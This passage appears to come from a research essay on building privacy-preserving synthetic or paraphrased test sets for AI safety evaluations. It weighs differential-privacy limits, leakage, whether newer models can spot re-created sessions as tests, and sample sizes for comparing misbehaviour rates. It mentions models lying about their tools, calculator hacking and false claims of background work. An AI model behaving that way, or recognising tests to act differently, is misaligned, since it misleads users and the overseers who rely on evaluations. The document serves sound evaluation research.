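Safety evaluators can therefore lose the details that cause rare failures. Suppose that each user contributes one conversation, that *ε* is 1 and *δ* is 0, and that only the pharmacist's conversation contains an unusual request that makes the candidate model fail. Suppose also that without her conversation, there is a 0.1% chance that the generating model would produce such a request in the synthetic test set. Including her conversation can raise that chance to at most *e* × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. The evaluators would still have at least a 99.7% chance of never seeing the request.

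If ten users made the same request, the inequality would apply ten times, once for each conversation added. The limit would then be *e*^10 × 0.1%, or about 2,200%. With seven or more users, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts how likely the request is to appear in the test set. Whether the request does appear depends on the method, and most methods need a pattern to be common enough to stand out from the added noise.

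A developer could keep more rare details by choosing a larger *ε*. But at *ε* = 8, the limit in this example exceeds 100% for a single user, so the guarantee would no longer stop the pharmacist's request from appearing. Preserving rare triggers conflicts with privacy because it requires letting one person's text change the result more, which is what the guarantee limits.

Triggers that many people share are much easier to preserve. People commonly ask chatbots to check a current rule, so a private synthetic set should contain many chances for a model to lie about its tools. It should also contain many sums, which might be enough to reveal calculator hacking. It would be much less likely to include a user who authorises the deletion of three virtual machines that the agent then can't find.

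### How private methods generate text

*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common approaches to generating synthetic text privately. In one, private training, a developer fine-tunes a language model on the real conversations. At each step, software calculates how each conversation would change the model, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. The developer can then generate any number of new conversations with no further loss of privacy, because the originals are no longer used.

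The other approach, called private evolution, leaves the generating model unchanged and makes the selection of its texts private. A model that has never seen the real conversations writes a batch of candidates. Each real conversation adds one vote to the candidate closest to it in meaning, and the software adds noise to the vote counts. The model then writes variations on the candidates with the most votes, and the process repeats. The pharmacist's conversation adds only one vote per round, so it would rarely be enough by itself to get an unusual candidate selected.

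Bao and colleagues' own method needs neither training nor repeated voting. It has four main steps:

1. Software turns each text into numbers, as Clio does.
2. It sorts similar texts into groups and keeps only the groups that are common enough.
3. It calculates an average for each remaining group and adds noise.
4. A model turns each noisy average back into text.

Bao and colleagues also add a protection that the standard definition lacks. Differential privacy allows a synthetic text to closely resemble a rare real one, provided that the resemblance would have been almost as likely if the real text had not been in the data. For example, a model might invent a pregnant pharmacist without having seen the real pharmacist's conversation. Bao and colleagues call a text infrequent if fewer than a chosen number of texts lie within a chosen distance of it in meaning, and their method limits the chance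 that any output falls near such a text. This protects the pharmacist better, but it also makes the test set less likely to include the unusual conversations that evaluators value.

In tests on four benchmarks, the method's output was about as useful as that of the best private method that requires one organisation to hold all the texts. The comparison is between two private methods, so it doesn't show how close either one's output comes to real conversations, or whether a candidate model would misbehave at the same rate as it would with real ones. Xin and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the leakage they measured but also made the text considerably less useful.

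The new method could nevertheless help fill the gaps in a developer's sample. Users' devices do the first processing, so nobody has to collect the original texts, and each device contacts the two servers in at most two short phases. Customers whose contracts forbid storage might agree to this even if they would never hand over their conversations. The protection depends on the two servers not colluding, which would be hard to believe if the same developer ran both.

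### Leaks from text without a guarantee

A developer could tell a model to write new conversations without copying private details, instead of using a mathematical method, but would then have no guaranteed limit on how often the model failed to follow the instruction.

The closest evidence on such failures comes from summaries and rewritten text. Annamalai and colleagues exposed private details when they attacked a copy of Clio, and Xin and colleagues did so when they tested rewriting meant to protect privacy.

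Neither result shows how often new conversations would leak details from real ones. A generator that draws on thousands of users should be less likely to reproduce any one of them than a model that rewrites a single record. But if a developer asks the generator for something similar to one real conversation, the result may be closer to a paraphrase, with similar risks. Searching the synthetic set for sentences that match the originals would catch copied wording, but not a copied combination of job, town, pregnancy and missing stock.

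### Whether models can spot a re-created session

The closest tests of whether a re-created conversation still looks real come from coding, and their results appear to disagree. Souly and colleagues re-created real Claude Code sessions by having one model summarise each task, then having an agent carry it out again while another model played the user and invented the tool results. Most of the models they asked couldn't tell the re-created sessions from the real ones. When shown a single session, the models were also about as likely to call it a test if it was real as if it was re-created.

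Ahlqvist and colleagues ran a similar test in September 2026 with newer models. They took the first user message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had a model simulate what followed, and compared each re-creation with the original. Both versions ended before the user's second message. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 judged the re-creation more realistic than the original in fewer than 20% of comparisons, even when the simulation used the best single technique for improving realism.

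The age of the judges probably explains most of the disagreement. Ahlqvist and colleagues also compared each re-creation with all 50 real sessions, regardless of task. The table shows how often the judge rated the re-creation more realistic, first for standard re-creations and then for those in which a model had criticised and revised each simulated step.

| Judge | Standard re-creation | Revised re-creation |
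|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 46.9% | 51.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 33.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 21.8% | 32.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Haiku 4.5, which belongs to the same generation as the models in Souly and colleagues' study, was also close to chance, but the newer models were not. A substitute that passes for real with one model may therefore fail with the next, so a developer would have to check it again for each candidate model.

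The comparison is also harder to pass when both sessions have the same task. With revised re-creations, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the re-creation 33.1% of the time when the tasks could differ, but less than 20% of the time when they were the same. A judge comparing unrelated sessions may mark down the real one because its task seems strange. If the task is the same, the judge has to rely on how the work proceeds. The two studies also used different simulated environments, and neither study's judges evaluated the other's sessions, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

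Neither study tested reworded conversations. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' matched test, the simulation started from a real user's message, so the invented tool results, or the agent's response to them, probably revealed it as a simulation. A paraphrased chat with no tool calls might therefore seem more realistic than these figures suggest. A wholly synthetic coding session is harder to make convincing, because OpenAI's tool simulator relied on the original session and code, and an invented session has neither.

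### An experiment to compare original and paraphrased prefixes

No published study appears to have compared misbehaviour rates on original and paraphrased versions of the same prefixes. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) ran a similar comparison, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash answered both original and anonymised prompts and a judge model compared the quality of the answers. But similar quality doesn't establish similar rates of misbehaviour, because lies about tools are rare enough that their rate could double without noticeably changing an average quality score.

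A paired experiment could answer the question. Researchers would draw a random sample of real prefixes and make a labelled and a paraphrased version of each. The same model would answer every version once, with the same settings and tools. A judge model would then check the replies for misbehaviour without being shown which version each reply answered.

For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers would count the pairs in which only the original led to a flag (*b*) and those in which only the paraphrase did (*c*). If paraphrasing made no difference, *b* and *c* should be about equal. Models don't give the same answer every time, so the researchers should also run the originals twice. The number of prefixes that lead to a flag in only one of those two runs shows how much disagreement to expect by chance.

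A reasonable aim would be to detect a change by a factor of 1.5, which is the median error of OpenAI's forecasts. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the misbehaviour rates on the original and paraphrased prefixes, the number of prefixes needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold is roughly:

*N* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a one-third fall in GPT-5.4's rate of lying about tools, from the observed 206.8 per 100,000 to 137.9, would take about 57,000 prefixes. Detecting a one-third fall in claims of background work, which occurred 8.3 times per 100,000, would take about 1.4 million. These estimates assume that failures on the two versions of a prefix are independent. If the same prefixes tend to cause failures in both versions, smaller samples would be enough.

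Even if both versions are flagged at the same rate, paraphrasing might have removed some rare triggers and created other failures. To check, researchers could take the prefixes that led to a flag in either version and have the model answer each version another 100 times. If the pharmacist's original question produced a false claim in 30 of 100 new replies and its paraphrase in 2, the rewording would have removed most of the trigger's effect. The researchers should include prefixes flagged only in the paraphrased version, because testing only those where the original had failed would make the paraphrases look safer than they are.

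Researchers could measure realism on the same material by asking the model whether the original and the paraphrase each came from a test. New synthetic conversations have no originals, so researchers would have to compare the results with those from a separate random sample of real conversations.

OpenAI could run all of this on its own traffic. Outside researchers could run the paraphrasing part on WildChat, whose conversations are public, so other people could check the judge's decisions. WildChat is less suitable for testing labels because its publishers have already removed many of the names.

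The result would affect both the legal and the technical argument. If paraphrases gave about the same rates and kept most of the triggers, a developer in Europe would find it harder to claim that it needed the original wording. If paraphrasing lowered a rate by a steady proportion, the developer could correct for that after checking that the proportion held for each new model, but it could not correct for triggers that paraphrasing had removed.
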